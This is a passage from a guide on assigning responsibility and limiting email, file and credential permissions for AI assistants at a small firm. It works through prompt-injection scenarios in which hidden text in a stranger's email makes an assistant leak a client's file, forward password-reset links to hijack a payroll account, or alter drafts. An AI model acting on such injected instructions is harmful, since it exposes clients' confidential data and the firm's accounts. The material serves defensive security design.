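The framework also covers how work is divided inside the deployer, which the Forum does not cover. Leaders set the permitted uses and the limits on data, product teams build and test the agent, security teams set baseline guardrails and try to break the agent, and users follow the policy and report problems. IMDA's worked example is a report-drafting system at the professional services firm PwC Singapore. One person owns the use case, a technology risk team advises on controls, the development team watches for changes in the underlying model, and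 subject specialists approve each draft. A firm of 40 might have two people doing all of this, but it can still record which of them is responsible for noticing model changes.

IMDA advises deployers to settle security, performance and data protection in their contracts with suppliers. It also advises them to ask for disclosures about what the agent can do, and for features such as separate identity tokens and logs of tool calls. If a supplier can't provide these, the deployer should consider using another product, building its own, or limiting how the agent is used, for instance by blocking its access to sensitive data. The Forum's list doesn't include this fallback, which a small firm is likely to need.

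The oldest of the four schemes comes from *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. They named three main parties: the model developer, the system deployer (who both builds and operates the assistant) and the user. They argued that at least one person or company should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, so that somebody has a reason to prevent it. To determine who is accountable, society would first agree on baseline practices for each party. After an incident, people could then ask who had departed from those practices in a way that let the harm happen.

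The division of responsibility could vary with the setting. In a footnote, Shavit and colleagues suggest that a doctor who uses a diagnostic agent in a hospital might carry more of the responsibility, while the company behind a consumer app sold as a personal diagnostic tool might carry more. They stress that they are not prescribing an allocation. They also left for later the hijacking of agents by attackers, which none of their practices covers, and the question of how to split the duties when two companies share a role. Their example of a scheduling assistant raises the second problem, because OpenAI runs the infrastructure, an outside company builds the app on it, and both count as the system deployer.

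| Role | Frontier Model Forum | ASD's ACSC and partners | IMDA | Shavit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Assesses general risks, works on injection defences | No separate label | Model developer | Model developer, who sets the model's broad behaviour |
| Assistant developer | Developer or deployer, depending on the passage | Developer, for design and development | Platform or system provider | System deployer |
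| Deployer | Sandbox, least privilege, monitoring, logs | Operator, for deployment and operation | Remains accountable for the agent | System deployer |
| Tool provider | Named, with no task | No separate label | Tooling provider, whom the deployer should hold to terms | A third party |
| User | Chooses uses and grants access | No label | Follows policy, trains, reports problems | Starts the agent and sets its goals |

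The schemes differ least on the deployer and most on the tool provider. They also use "user" for people in very different positions. The Forum's user acquires an agent and sets its permissions, as someone installing an assistant on a home computer would. An employee at the firm does neither and uses the agent that the technical staff set up.

### What the model providers accept and pass on

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including developers, businesses and the end users of other companies' software. Anthropic calls them all "users", a term that covers both a firm and its employees. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, gives the policy's effective date as 12 November 2026. Users are responsible for ensuring that the agents they build or deploy comply with the policy, including in what the agents do through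 tools, browsers and connected systems.

Anthropic monitors use, blocks some outputs in real time, and can limit or suspend accounts it suspects of breaking the rules. These measures mostly address misuse by customers. The company makes no promise in the policy about how well its models resist instructions hidden in an email.

Anthropic tells deployers how to design some assistants. Before an assistant gives an individual legal advice, for example, a qualified person must review the advice and the individual must know that AI helped produce it. If the firm's assistant told Ms Okafor the renewal date in her lease, that would probably count as information rather than advice. But a qualified person would have to review a message advising her whether she had a right to renew.

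ConductAtlas quotes a clause in the commercial terms in which the business customer agrees to defend Anthropic against certain third-party claims and to cover any resulting judgment. The clause covers claims related to the customer's inputs or to use that breaks the policy. A stranger's email becomes part of the input when the firm's harness puts it in the prompt. On that reading, if Ms Okafor sued Anthropic over a leaked file, the firm might have to pay for Anthropic's defence, although a court could read the clause more narrowly. A reseller's 2025 copy of the terms also states that Anthropic is not responsible for third-party features a customer chooses to use.

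OpenAI's terms divide responsibility in a similar way. Its business agreement makes the customer responsible for everything that happens under the customer's account, including what people do through an application the customer built. Under a 2025 version of the agreement, the customer chooses whether to use third-party services, which come with their own terms. Someone who builds a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT, is responsible under OpenAI's *Service Terms* for ensuring that any outside service it calls complies with OpenAI's rules for developers.

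Those rules, OpenAI's *App Developer Terms*, are one of the few places where a tool provider takes on obligations. They cover custom apps and connectors that link OpenAI's products to other services. The contract is between OpenAI and whoever builds the connector, so a firm that only installs the connector is not a party to it. If the firm's staff wrote their own connector for ChatGPT, the firm would take on the tool provider's obligations as well as the deployer's.

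On 30 September 2026, OpenAI added terms for its autonomous agents, which it calls Dots. According to ConductAtlas's summary, users must give the agents clear instructions, set appropriate limits and monitor what they do, and users are liable for transactions the agents make for them. An individual who turns one on therefore takes over part of the work that the Forum assigns to deployers.

OpenAI takes on more of the technical work when it supplies the whole product. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent that could reach services such as Google Drive through connectors, with limited network access for its terminal and controls carried over from an earlier product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds that this agent needed the user's approval for sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout. This fits the Forum's premise, because OpenAI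 controlled both the model and the harness. But a company that builds a safeguard has not necessarily agreed to pay when it fails, so a customer should check for each commitment separately.

Google and Microsoft also do some of the defensive work. The Frontier Model Forum cites Google's layered defences against indirect injection in Gemini, and Microsoft's Prompt Shields, which inspect text for signs of an attack. Customers who build business agents with Google's Gemini Enterprise or Microsoft's Copilot Studio set the triggers, actions and guardrails. Staufer and colleagues found that these agents can then run when a new email arrives, with no person involved. The customer therefore decides whether an email from a stranger can start the agent.

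### One leaked client file

Suppose an employee asks the assistant for a mail summary, and hidden text in a stranger's email makes it send Ms Okafor's file to an outside address, as in the attack described earlier. The table shows what each party should have done, according to the four schemes and the providers' terms.

| Duty | Who holds it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the assistant's access and the addresses it can write to | The firm | Clear |
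| Keep a log of what the model read and did | The firm | Clear |
| Train the model to resist injected instructions | The model provider | Clear, with no agreed standard |
| Detect the hidden text before the model acts on it | The model provider and the firm | Shared |
| Check the message before it goes out | The firm sets the rule, the employee applies it | Shared |
| Test the complete assistant | The firm, relying on the provider's tests of the model | Shared |
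| Mark or remove hidden text in the connector | Nobody | Open |
| Warn the firm if a model update weakens its resistance | Nobody, unless a contract covers it | Open |
| Compensate Ms Okafor | Nobody under these schemes | Open |

The firm's clearest failure was the combination of access it gave the assistant. The Frontier Model Forum lists three restrictions that reduce the risk from this kind of attack: processing mail only from trusted senders, limiting how much of the inbox the assistant can see, or sending mail only to approved recipients. The model provider could not have set any of these sensibly, because it didn't know who the firm's clients were.

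The model provider's duty is clear in one sense, since only the provider can retrain the model, but none of the schemes sets an acceptable failure rate. No training method reliably prevents injection, so the leak doesn't show that the provider was negligent. Shavit and colleagues wrote more generally in 2023 that a model developer could not guarantee a model's behaviour to the companies building on it. A provider that can't guarantee a result can still owe a certain amount of effort, but nobody has agreed how much.

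The shared duties tend to fail at the boundary between one party's share and the next. The firm might skip its own filter because the provider advertises one, while the provider expects customers to add theirs. Approval has a similar weakness. If the harness had asked the employee to approve the draft, after 30 harmless ones that morning, the firm could say that a person had checked the message even if the employee had barely read it. The Forum warns that when users click through such requests, approval may create an "illusion of oversight".

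The tool provider and the client are at the bottom of the table. The connector passed on the hidden text unchanged, and none of the four schemes gives the connector's maker a specific duty to do otherwise. The firm could examine the text in its own harness, as the Five Eyes agencies recommend for tool responses, but then the firm would be doing that job too. Ms Okafor has no role of her own in any of the schemes. The principle that Shavit and colleagues proposed would require someone to be accountable for her loss but would not identify who, so she would have to rely on the law.

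The firm might also have broken its provider's rules. Anthropic forbids customers to use its products to violate privacy laws, for example by sharing personal information without consent, and holds them responsible for their agents' compliance. The firm did not intend to share anything, and the policy does not make clear whether it "used" the product to do so when an attacker was steering the assistant.

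### Can everyone point to someone else?

"Shared responsibility" can be criticised for letting each party blame another. Shavit and colleagues illustrated this problem in 2023 with an example in which a user outside Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model developer could have made the model more reliable, and the system deployer could have required approval for purchases. The user could have declined to delegate shopping to a system known to make mistakes. Even the airline could have required a person's consent. Since each of them could have prevented the purchase, each can blame the others, and in the worst case the blame could fall on a party that had no reasonable way to prevent it.

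After the leak at the firm, the model provider could blame the permissions, the firm could blame the model, and the connector's maker could blame both, and each would be right. To divide responsibility among them, someone would need to know what each had done before the leak, and agent makers publish little about that.

Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. They checked eight safety fields for each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 fields (56%). The share of empty fields was lowest for chat assistants (44%) and highest for enterprise products that a business might use to build an assistant (66%). Only four of the 30 agents had a system card, or safety report, about the agent itself rather than the underlying model. The makers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information about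 testing by outsiders for 23.

Staufer and colleagues use HubSpot, which sells business software, as a case study of how divided responsibility affects a customer. HubSpot lets companies build agents by filling in templates. It requires approval of actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. HubSpot had an outside company test the product for weaknesses but published neither the methods nor the results. Staufer and colleagues describe the finished agent as a joint product of the platform and the customer, neither of which fully controls or sees what the other contributed. They call the wider effect "accountability diffusion".

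An empty field means that the researchers found no public information, but the company may still have tested its agent privately. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on only four of the 30. The data are also nearly a year old. An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), similarly found plenty of information on capabilities and little on safety, but the inclusion criteria changed too much between editions to measure progress. Both indexes show that a customer usually can't check beforehand whether a supplier has done its share, but they don't show that companies escape blame after an incident.

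Model providers can reasonably reply that only the deployer knows the data and the task. A request to send a file to an unfamiliar address looks much the same to the provider whether the recipient is a new client or a thief. The firm knows that Ms Okafor's file is confidential and can find out who should receive it. Staufer and colleagues accept part of this argument, writing that the platform cannot anticipate every setting in which customers will deploy an agent, and that a valid evaluation depends on the agent's tools and autonomy in that setting. If the provider had to prevent every leak itself, it would also need to inspect far more of its customers' correspondence, and clients like Ms Okafor might object to that.

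This is convincing for permissions, recipients and approvals, but not for facts the deployer cannot discover, such as whether last month's update made the model easier to fool, or what the connector's maker does with the text that passes through it. The provider or the toolmaker knows these things, so the Forum's premise about control needs a second rule that a party should tell the others what it knows if they need it for their own duties. IMDA comes closest to this when it advises deployers to require disclosures from suppliers. A bank can probably get those disclosures, but a 40-person firm that rents a model on standard terms has very little bargaining power.

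Control also depends on what suppliers offer. If a connector can be set only to read the whole mailbox or nothing, the firm has little control over the setting, and it would be unfair to treat the result as entirely the firm's decision. Still, the firm can always refuse to connect the mailbox. For each duty that nobody holds, it can ask the supplier for a written commitment. If the supplier gives none, the firm can follow IMDA's fallback and prevent the assistant from accessing client files.

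## Choosing email and file permissions

If the firm connects its assistant to mail and client files, someone on the technical staff has to pick scopes from a list that Google or Microsoft publishes. This choice limits the damage the assistant can do more reliably than anything they write in the prompt. A sensible approach is to list the data and actions each task needs, choose the narrowest scopes that cover them, and remove any scope that no task uses.

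### Tasks before scopes

Suppose the firm's employees ask for five things.

| Task | Data it needs | Action it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the morning's mail | The text of unread messages | None |
| List clients still waiting for a reply | Senders, recipients and dates | None |
| Answer a client's question, such as when Ms Okafor's lease is up for renewal | The client's messages and one file | Send an email |
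| Prepare a reply for the employee to check | One thread | Save a draft |
| Find a message while a colleague is on holiday | The colleague's mailbox | None |

An entry for just "email access" would be useless here because the tasks need quite different kinds of access. The list of waiting clients never requires the text of a message, and only one task has to send anything.

According to Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes*, developers whose apps Google reviews must say which feature needs each scope, and Google rejects scopes for features the developers haven't built. The firm could adopt the same rule and refuse any scope that doesn't match a row in the table.

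### Reading, drafting and sending mail

The next table shows which scopes fit which needs, based on Google's and Microsoft's developer documentation. The Microsoft permissions are for Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to access mail, files and calendars in Microsoft 365.

| What the assistant may do | Gmail | Microsoft Graph |
|---|---|---|
| See senders, subjects and dates but not the text | gmail.metadata | Mail.ReadBasic |
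| Read every message in the mailbox | gmail.readonly | Mail.Read |
| Save drafts but not send | No such scope | Mail.ReadWrite |
| Save drafts and send | gmail.compose | Mail.ReadWrite with Mail.Send |
| Send only | gmail.send | Mail.Send |
| Read one label, sender or period only | No such scope | No such permission |

The metadata scopes exclude message bodies and attachments, and either scope is enough to list the waiting clients. They reduce the risk of prompt injection but don't eliminate it, because a stranger can also put instructions in the subject line.

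Microsoft has separate permissions for drafting and sending email. The software company Unique uses this separation in the connector described in its *Outlook Semantic MCP*. The connector asks for Mail.ReadWrite but not Mail.Send, so it can save drafts but not send them, and the user sends them from Outlook. However, Mail.ReadWrite also lets the assistant change and delete mail. A hijacked assistant could delete a client's complaint, or change the bank details in an employee's draft, which the employee might then send without noticing.

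Gmail has no scope that allows drafting without sending. The gmail.compose scope covers both, and so does gmail.modify, which a developer might request just to mark messages as read. The easiest workaround is for the harness to show the suggested reply on screen and let the employee paste it into Gmail, which needs no drafting scope. If employees find that too tedious, the staff can write a small program that holds the gmail.compose credential and gives the assistant a single operation, "save draft".

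Google also sorts its scopes by sensitivity. Sending mail is "sensitive", while reading headers, reading messages and composing are in the stricter "restricted" class. This makes sense as a measure of how much of a user's data an app can see, but a developer could easily misread it as a measure of what a prompt-injected assistant can do. It measures that poorly, because sending is how the stolen data gets out. One cell of Google's table recommends gmail.compose for apps that only send mail and don't manage drafts, although the narrower gmail.send is enough and Google recommends it elsewhere on the same page.

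A connector that uses the older mail protocols IMAP or SMTP to reach Gmail must request full access, which includes permanent deletion. Rewriting the connector to use the Gmail API makes the narrower scopes available.

### Limits the deployer has to build

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend limiting access by resource, operation and time. Mail scopes limit operations fairly well, but they limit resources only to a whole mailbox and don't limit the age of the messages. Microsoft's permission names combine a resource, an operation and a constraint such as "All", "Shared" or "Selected", a pattern that doesn't include a sender or a date.

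Gmail has a partial exception for add-ons, which are small programs that run inside Gmail. An add-on can use scopes that work only while the user is running it, and their names refer to the "current" message. These scopes suit an assistant that prepares a reply to an open thread, but they don't allow one to check the inbox every five minutes. The add-on's compose scope still includes permission to send email.

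The firm has to build any narrower limit itself. One option is a filtering proxy, a program that sits between the harness and the mail service. The proxy holds the gmail.readonly or Mail.Read credential, and the harness has no access to it. When the model requests a search, the proxy adds fixed conditions, such as one client's label and the last 90 days, and checks each result against them before passing it on. An injection can change the search term but not the conditions, because the model doesn't write them.

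Enprivacy, a company whose product scans Gmail, does something similar. According to its *Gmail (OAuth flow)*, gmail.readonly grants access to the whole mailbox, and the company limits its queries to the inbox "in application logic". Customers have to trust that code, because Google would still allow a wider search. The firm's proxy would have the same weakness. A bug in the proxy, or a thief who copied its credential, would expose all 50,000 messages.

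A separate mailbox is cruder and in some ways safer. The staff set up a new account, have a mail rule copy the relevant messages into it, and connect the assistant only to that account. The mail service then limits the assistant to those messages. Deleting messages from the account after 90 days also limits how far back the assistant can read. But the firm has to protect a second copy of confidential correspondence, and a rule that matches only the sender's displayed name will copy in messages from anyone who fakes that name.

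Sending needs its own control because neither gmail.send nor Mail.Send restricts the recipient. A sending proxy can compare every address in the To, Cc and Bcc fields with a list of clients. It should not allow everyone already in the thread, since a stranger who starts a malicious thread is also in it. A general client list would still let the assistant send one client named Martin the accounts of another, so it is better to allow only the client whose files the assistant opened for that task. The assistant will not be able to email new clients until someone adds them to the list.

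### One file or the whole drive

Answering Ms Okafor takes one file, her lease. Both Google and Microsoft can grant access to single files, though not equally easily.

With Google's drive.file scope, the employee opens the Google Picker, a window that looks much like Drive, and selects the files that the assistant may use. Google's *DriveScopes* describes the scope as covering "only the specific Google Drive files you use with this app", while drive.readonly covers all of the user's files. Google recommends drive.file as a replacement for drive.readonly, but drive.file also allows the assistant to edit and delete the chosen files, and Google lists no read-only version.

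The selections also accumulate, because Google lets an app keep access to files that the user selected earlier. An employee who picks two files every working day will have given the assistant access to about 500 files after a year, unless someone revokes access to the old ones.

Microsoft's Files.SelectedOperations.Selected permission restricts an application to files that someone has assigned to it in SharePoint or OneDrive. An administrator has to consent first, which is reasonable for a standing set of templates but far too slow for a single lease. A preview permission, Files.Read.Selected, looks closer to the Picker and expires several hours after the user selects a file. But it works only with Office file handlers, and Microsoft tells developers not to use it for calling Graph directly.

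A more basic problem with access to single files is that the employee must find the lease before the assistant can read it, and finding it was much of the work. Google accepts the drive.readonly scope where picking individual files "justifiably does not fit", and a search assistant probably qualifies.

As a compromise on Google Drive, the firm could also have the assistant search titles with drive.metadata.readonly, which doesn't include file contents, and then open the Picker with only its five best matches for the employee to choose from. Google doesn't let a desktop or mobile app combine the Picker request with any other scope, so the title search would need its own authorisation. Titles can also reveal sensitive information. For example, the title "Okafor, notice of eviction" links Okafor to an eviction even if the file is never opened.

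### One user or every mailbox

In Microsoft Graph, the name Mail.Read refers to two permissions. The delegated version lets the assistant read the mailbox of the signed-in employee. The application version lets it read every mailbox in the organisation with nobody signed in. At the firm, the delegated version covers 50,000 messages and the application version covers two million, but an auditor who sees only the name in a list can't tell which the firm has granted. Mail.Send also has two versions, and the application version lets the assistant send mail as any employee.

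With a delegated permission, the assistant can never do more than the user. In Microsoft's example, an app with delegated Files.Read.All acts for a user called Tom and, despite the "All", can read only the files Tom can already open. The assistant's access is therefore the overlap between its own permissions and the employee's. This gives the firm a reason to tidy up its file sharing first. If all 40 employees can open all 200,000 files, a delegated permission exposes as many files as an application permission.

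An assistant that runs overnight with nobody signed in may need application permissions. Microsoft lets administrators restrict such an app to specific mailboxes. The firm could limit it to the shared mailbox for appointment requests, exposing 2,000 messages instead of two million. With Google, an app can reach every mailbox through a service account with domain-wide delegation, which can act for users across the organisation. Only these accounts can use the scope for managing forwarding rules. A mail assistant doesn't need that scope, and an attacker who obtained it could set up forwarding to keep receiving copies of new mail.

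Microsoft's delegated permission Mail.Read.Shared lets the assistant read mail that other people, such as the colleague on holiday, have shared with the employee. If one colleague has shared a mailbox of the usual size, this permission doubles the number of messages the assistant can read to 100,000.

### Removing what is left over

On Microsoft 365, mapping the five tasks directly to delegated permissions produces six: Mail.ReadBasic, Mail.Read, Mail.ReadWrite, Mail.Send, Mail.Read.Shared and Files.Read.All. The first two are redundant because Mail.ReadWrite already includes reading, so deleting them doesn't reduce the assistant's access.

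To reduce the access, the firm has to change the tasks. If the assistant only drafts the answer to Ms Okafor, it doesn't need Mail.Send. If employees on holiday ask a colleague to watch their mail instead of the assistant, it doesn't need Mail.Read.Shared either. If the harness shows suggested replies on screen and doesn't save them in Outlook, Mail.Read can replace Mail.ReadWrite, and the assistant can no longer change or delete anything. That leaves Mail.Read and Files.Read.All. The Google equivalents are gmail.readonly and drive.readonly.

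If the assistant can't send mail, employees would have to paste and send every reply themselves, perhaps 30 times a day. For an assistant that reads strangers' mail, this extra work seems worthwhile for the first few months. The assistant may still leak data through links and images, so developers also need to limit how it combines untrusted text with outgoing actions.

A single credential for every task would also give the agent access to every message and file while it lists waiting clients, because other tasks need that access. Listing them requires only metadata. The firm could give that task its own credential, or use permissions that change during a task.

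An assistant keeps its old access after a developer removes a scope from the code, because the tokens issued when employees consented still grant it. Google tells developers to revoke those tokens, ask users to consent again so that the new tokens carry only the narrower scopes, and then delete the old scope from the app's configuration.

### What each level of access exposes

The table shows, for four levels of access, how far an injection could reach and which tasks the firm gives up. The last two levels assume the firm has built a proxy or a separate mailbox.

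| Access | Messages within reach | Share of the firm's mail | What stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every mailbox | 2,000,000 | 100% | Nothing |
| One user's mailbox | 50,000 | 2.5% | Searching a colleague's mail |
| One client's folder | 600 | 0.03% | Also the morning summary and the list of waiting clients |
| One thread | 12 | 0.0006% | Also any answer that depends on an earlier thread |

The first reduction is the easiest to recommend because it cuts exposure by a factor of 40 and prevents the agent from doing only one occasional task. Narrowing access from a mailbox to a folder cuts exposure by another factor of 83, but the agent can no longer do two everyday tasks, because new mail arrives in the inbox and most of it comes from other people.

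The last step has a less obvious drawback. Suppose the 12-message thread contains Ms Okafor's question and the lease gives a renewal date in March, but last year she and the landlord agreed in a different thread to move it to June. An assistant that can read only the current thread won't report that something is missing and will confidently give the wrong date. With access to the 600-message folder, it could have found the change, provided someone had filed the other thread correctly.

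Limiting access by message age may be the best tradeoff between exposure and usefulness for the morning summary. If an employee's 50,000 messages built up evenly over five years, about 2,500 of them are from the last 90 days. A proxy that lets the agent read only those messages removes 95% of the exposure, and the agent can still write the summary and most replies. However, it can't see older messages that may matter, such as one about last year's change to the lease.

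The value of separate credentials depends on how attacks succeed. Suppose an attacker emails all 40 employees, and each employee asks the assistant to read the message. Each email independently has a 5% chance of working, and each mailbox holds 50,000 messages. With one credential per mailbox, the expected exposure is 40 × 0.05 × 50,000, or 100,000 messages. With one credential for all the mailboxes, a single success exposes all 2 million messages. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, about 87%, so the expected exposure is about 1.74 million messages.

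But an email that fools one copy of the assistant may well fool all of them. If the 40 attempts always succeed or fail together, both arrangements have a 5% chance of exposing all two million messages, for an expected exposure of 100,000. Separate credentials still help, because the attacker needs 40 employees to have the assistant read the email, and any of them might notice something odd and report it.

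The number of messages is only a rough measure of harm. Twelve messages about a client's divorce may matter more than 10,000 newsletters. The count is still useful for comparing designs because the firm can calculate it before anyone reads the mail.

### Why an inbox resists least privilege

ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an over-privileged calendar bot and an over-privileged email assistant. For both, the firm should first limit access to the data of the user making the request. The calendar bot is then reasonably safe, because it needs only the user's busy times to find a free hour, and a program can supply those without event titles or guest names. The email assistant still has access to a mailbox of 50,000 messages, and no similarly simple summary can replace them.

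Email access is hard to narrow partly because nobody knows which messages are relevant before reading them. A search for "Okafor" or a filter by sender will miss a note from the landlord's agent about "the Mill Street unit", even if that note contains the new renewal date. Letting the mail service run the search keeps most of the other text out of the prompt, which might contain only a dozen messages for an ordinary task. But the credential still has to cover everything the search might return, so an attacker who controls the assistant can search for something else.

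Strangers can also send mail to an inbox, whereas employees usually choose which files go into a client folder. The Frontier Model Forum suggests processing mail only from trusted senders, which would keep out many injections, but it accepts that such limits can make an agent less useful. At this firm, the restriction would exclude every prospective client. It also wouldn't stop an attacker who had broken into a real client's account.

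An assistant that can read and send email may give an attacker access to accounts that no one connected to the assistant, because password reset links arrive by email. Suppose an attacker enters an employee's address on the website of the firm's payroll service and clicks "forgot password". The service emails the employee a reset link. If the attacker has also planted an injection that makes the assistant find the newest reset message and forward the link, the attacker can choose a new password and take over the payroll account. The attacker caused this message to arrive after the firm approved the assistant's permissions, so a count of the messages stored at that time would understate the exposure.

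A 90-day limit doesn't help here because the reset message is seconds old. A proxy could withhold mail from known account services and messages that appear to contain a reset link or login code, but it would miss some. Requiring a second factor for login, such as a physical key, protects the payroll account better because the email alone is no longer enough to log in. Limiting the agent to the client folder or the single thread avoids the problem, as long as the filing rule never puts reset messages there.

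### How much access connectors get

Microsoft offers "agent identities" for AI assistants and prevents administrators from granting them certain powerful permissions. In June 2026, a tester at the Swiss company Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions across 79 resources to agent identities. According to the company's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), the system blocked 97 of them (9%) and allowed 944. The company classed six of the allowed Microsoft Graph permissions as dangerous or relevant to "Tier 0", the level of access that could let an attacker take over an organisation's whole identity system.

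This result is about the upper limit. It doesn't show how many firms grant those six permissions, and most of the 944 may be harmless. Microsoft expects to change its list over time. But a firm can't assume that a permission is safe for an assistant just because the system let someone grant it.

Microsoft didn't design the blocks to protect a mailbox. It blocks permissions that manage every user account or every application, but leaves delegated Mail.Read and Files.Read available because they are "bounded to that user's data". That is a fair definition of privilege for someone protecting the organisation's administrative controls, but it doesn't protect Ms Okafor, whose correspondence is in that user's data. Microsoft also writes that only lower-privileged roles are available to agents, yet its list of permitted roles includes Exchange Administrator, which manages the organisation's mail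 system.

Connectors for the same service can request very different amounts of access. Unique's Outlook connector doesn't request Mail.Send, the permission to send mail. Veryfront's *Microsoft Outlook* lists the permissions customers should add when setting up the company's connector. These cover reading, changing and sending mail, reading and changing shared mail and calendars, and offline_access, which keeps the access working when the user is away. A customer who wanted all of those features would need most of these permissions, but one who wanted only a morning summary would be granting unnecessary power to send and delete mail. These are two vendors' instructions and don't show what is typical.

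A customer can't always get an app with narrower permissions. In a post on Asana's user forum, *Support Google Drive Integration Using Restricted drive.file OAuth Scope*, a customer explains that their organisation blocks any app that requests full access to Google Drive, and asks Asana, which makes project-management software, to switch to the narrower drive.file scope. This is only one customer's request, but it shows that a careful firm can refuse the connection when a supplier offers only the broad scope, and ask for a narrower one.

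In August 2025 Microsoft changed its default app consent policy so that users could no longer grant four permissions covering all files and sites on their own, as the specialist blog Topedia reports in *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions*. Twenty more followed by late November, including ones for Outlook mail. An administrator now has to approve these requests in organisations that use the default policy rather than their own. Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy will block 8 additional permissions* adds that users who had already consented to an app can keep using it. If one of the firm's employees connected a mail assistant in early 2025 and forgot about it, the assistant may still have access, so an audit has to include old grants as well as new requests.

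The firm can also use the log of tool calls to look for access the assistant doesn't need. If the assistant opened 1,500 different messages in a month, 3% of one employee's mailbox, access to the other 97% isn't necessarily excessive, because a later question may concern any of it. Unused actions are easier to judge. If the assistant has had permission to delete mail for three months and has never deleted a message, the firm can remove that permission and see whether anyone complains.

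## Identity, expiring credentials and permissions for a single task

Scopes limit what an assistant can do with a credential, but they don't determine whose credential it uses or how long that credential lasts. At the invented firm, two assistants could read the same employee's mail, one with the employee's password and the other with a token that expires after an hour. The second assistant is easier to shut off and to tell apart from the employee in the mail log.

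### Why an assistant should not borrow a login

The quickest way to connect an assistant is to give it an employee's username and password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo (27 August 2026), says that individuals and companies commonly do this, and calls credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts".

If the assistant signs in with the employee's password, choosing between Mail.Read and Mail.Send has no effect, because a password has no scopes. The same login probably opens the payroll service and the staff directory too. To cut off the assistant, the firm has to change the employee's password. And if the employee denies sending an email that gave away Ms Okafor's file, the firm can't disprove the denial, because the log shows the employee's name either way. Security specialists call the missing property non-repudiation, meaning that a person can't credibly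 deny an action recorded under their name.

An assistant that runs on an employee's laptop under the employee's own account has much the same problem, even if nobody has typed in a password. NIST warns that the assistant can impersonate the user and that such set-ups encourage people to store credentials in local files. The post recommends a hardened harness or a sandbox for assistants that must run locally.

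ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity and an entry in a register, then periodically comparing the register with the agents that are actually running. This comparison would catch an assistant that an employee set up and forgot. A separate identity is not enough for the firm, though, because the assistant still acts for somebody. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the usual identity standards were designed for predictable software and a single authenticated party. When an assistant answers an employee's question about a lease, there are two parties, the assistant and the employee.

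Outside the firm, it is harder to link an agent to the person who authorised it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* reports that two industry coalitions told NIST that bot detectors exist to block automation, not to recognise an agent that a person has authorised. The coalitions asked for standards that tie an agent to that person cryptographically. The problem also exists inside government. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that the US government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity.

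### One request through OAuth

OAuth 2.0 is the standard that lets an application act for a user without the user's password. Google and Microsoft use it for mail and files. The request about Ms Okafor's lease would use it as follows.

1. **Registration.** The technical staff register the assistant with the mail provider, which gives it an identifier and a secret of its own.
2. **Consent.** The harness sends the employee's browser to the provider's login page. The employee signs in there, so the harness never receives the password, and approves the scopes on the screen. For some scopes an administrator has to approve instead.
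3. **Token.** The provider returns a short-lived code. The harness exchanges the code for an access token, which typically lasts about an hour, and a refresh token, which it can use to get more access tokens.
4. **Tool call.** The model outputs a search for "Okafor", and the harness attaches the access token to the request. A well-built harness keeps the token out of the prompt, so an injection can't make the model repeat it.
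5. **Check.** The mail service verifies that the token is genuine and current, that the issuer meant it for this service, and that its scopes cover reading mail.
6. **Expiry.** After an hour the service rejects the access token. The harness uses the refresh token to get a new one without asking the employee again.
7. **Revocation.** The employee or an administrator withdraws consent, and the provider stops issuing new access tokens. One that it has already issued may work until it expires, unless the mail service also checks for revocation.

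The sixth step is easy to overlook. A developer can truthfully say that the assistant uses one-hour tokens even though it has had access since January. If it ran for eight hours on each of 250 working days, it would use about 2,000 access tokens on a single consent. Short expiry protects the firm from somebody who copies an access token, but it does very little to limit the assistant.

OAuth also lets the mail service record both the user and the application, because the service issued the token to that registered application on that user's behalf. A later extension, token exchange (RFC 8693), has separate fields for the "subject", whose authority is being used, and the "actor" using it. The table compares the resulting records.

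| In the record | Borrowed login | Delegated token |
|---|---|---|
| On whose behalf | The employee | The employee |
| Who acted | The employee | The assistant |
| Authority available | Everything the employee may do | Reading mail |
| Authority ends | When the password changes | At 10:40, unless the harness renews it |
| Which request | Unknown | Request 318, if the harness adds the number |

NIST has a similar record in mind. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes logs that trace an action to the agent and then to the human who delegated the permission.

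Even with this record, the firm can't tell whether the employee or a stranger's email prompted the action. To find out, it needs the text the model received, which it can look up by request number.

### When somebody steals a token

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone with a copy can use. API keys, the long fixed strings that many services issue to developers, are usually worse. In the August post, NIST notes that they give broad access with no scopes and don't prove who is calling. People leave them in configuration files, notes and logs. The firm's log of tool calls could also contain credentials if the harness records each request in full, so staff should remove them before saving anything.

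If a thief copies a credential and the firm takes 30 days to notice, a fixed key works for the full 30 days, while a one-hour access token works for at most an hour. But a thief who also has the refresh token and the harness's secret can keep renewing access just as the assistant does.

Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) makes a copied token much less useful. The harness creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one. The provider ties the token to the public key, and the harness signs each request to prove that it has the private key, which a thief with only the token can't do.

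DPoP doesn't help against prompt injection. When a hidden instruction makes the model call the send tool, the legitimate harness attaches a valid token and signs the request correctly. Expiry doesn't help either, because the attack happens while the token is still valid. These measures protect the credential from outsiders, but a firm that has adopted all of them still has to restrict what the assistant can do with it.

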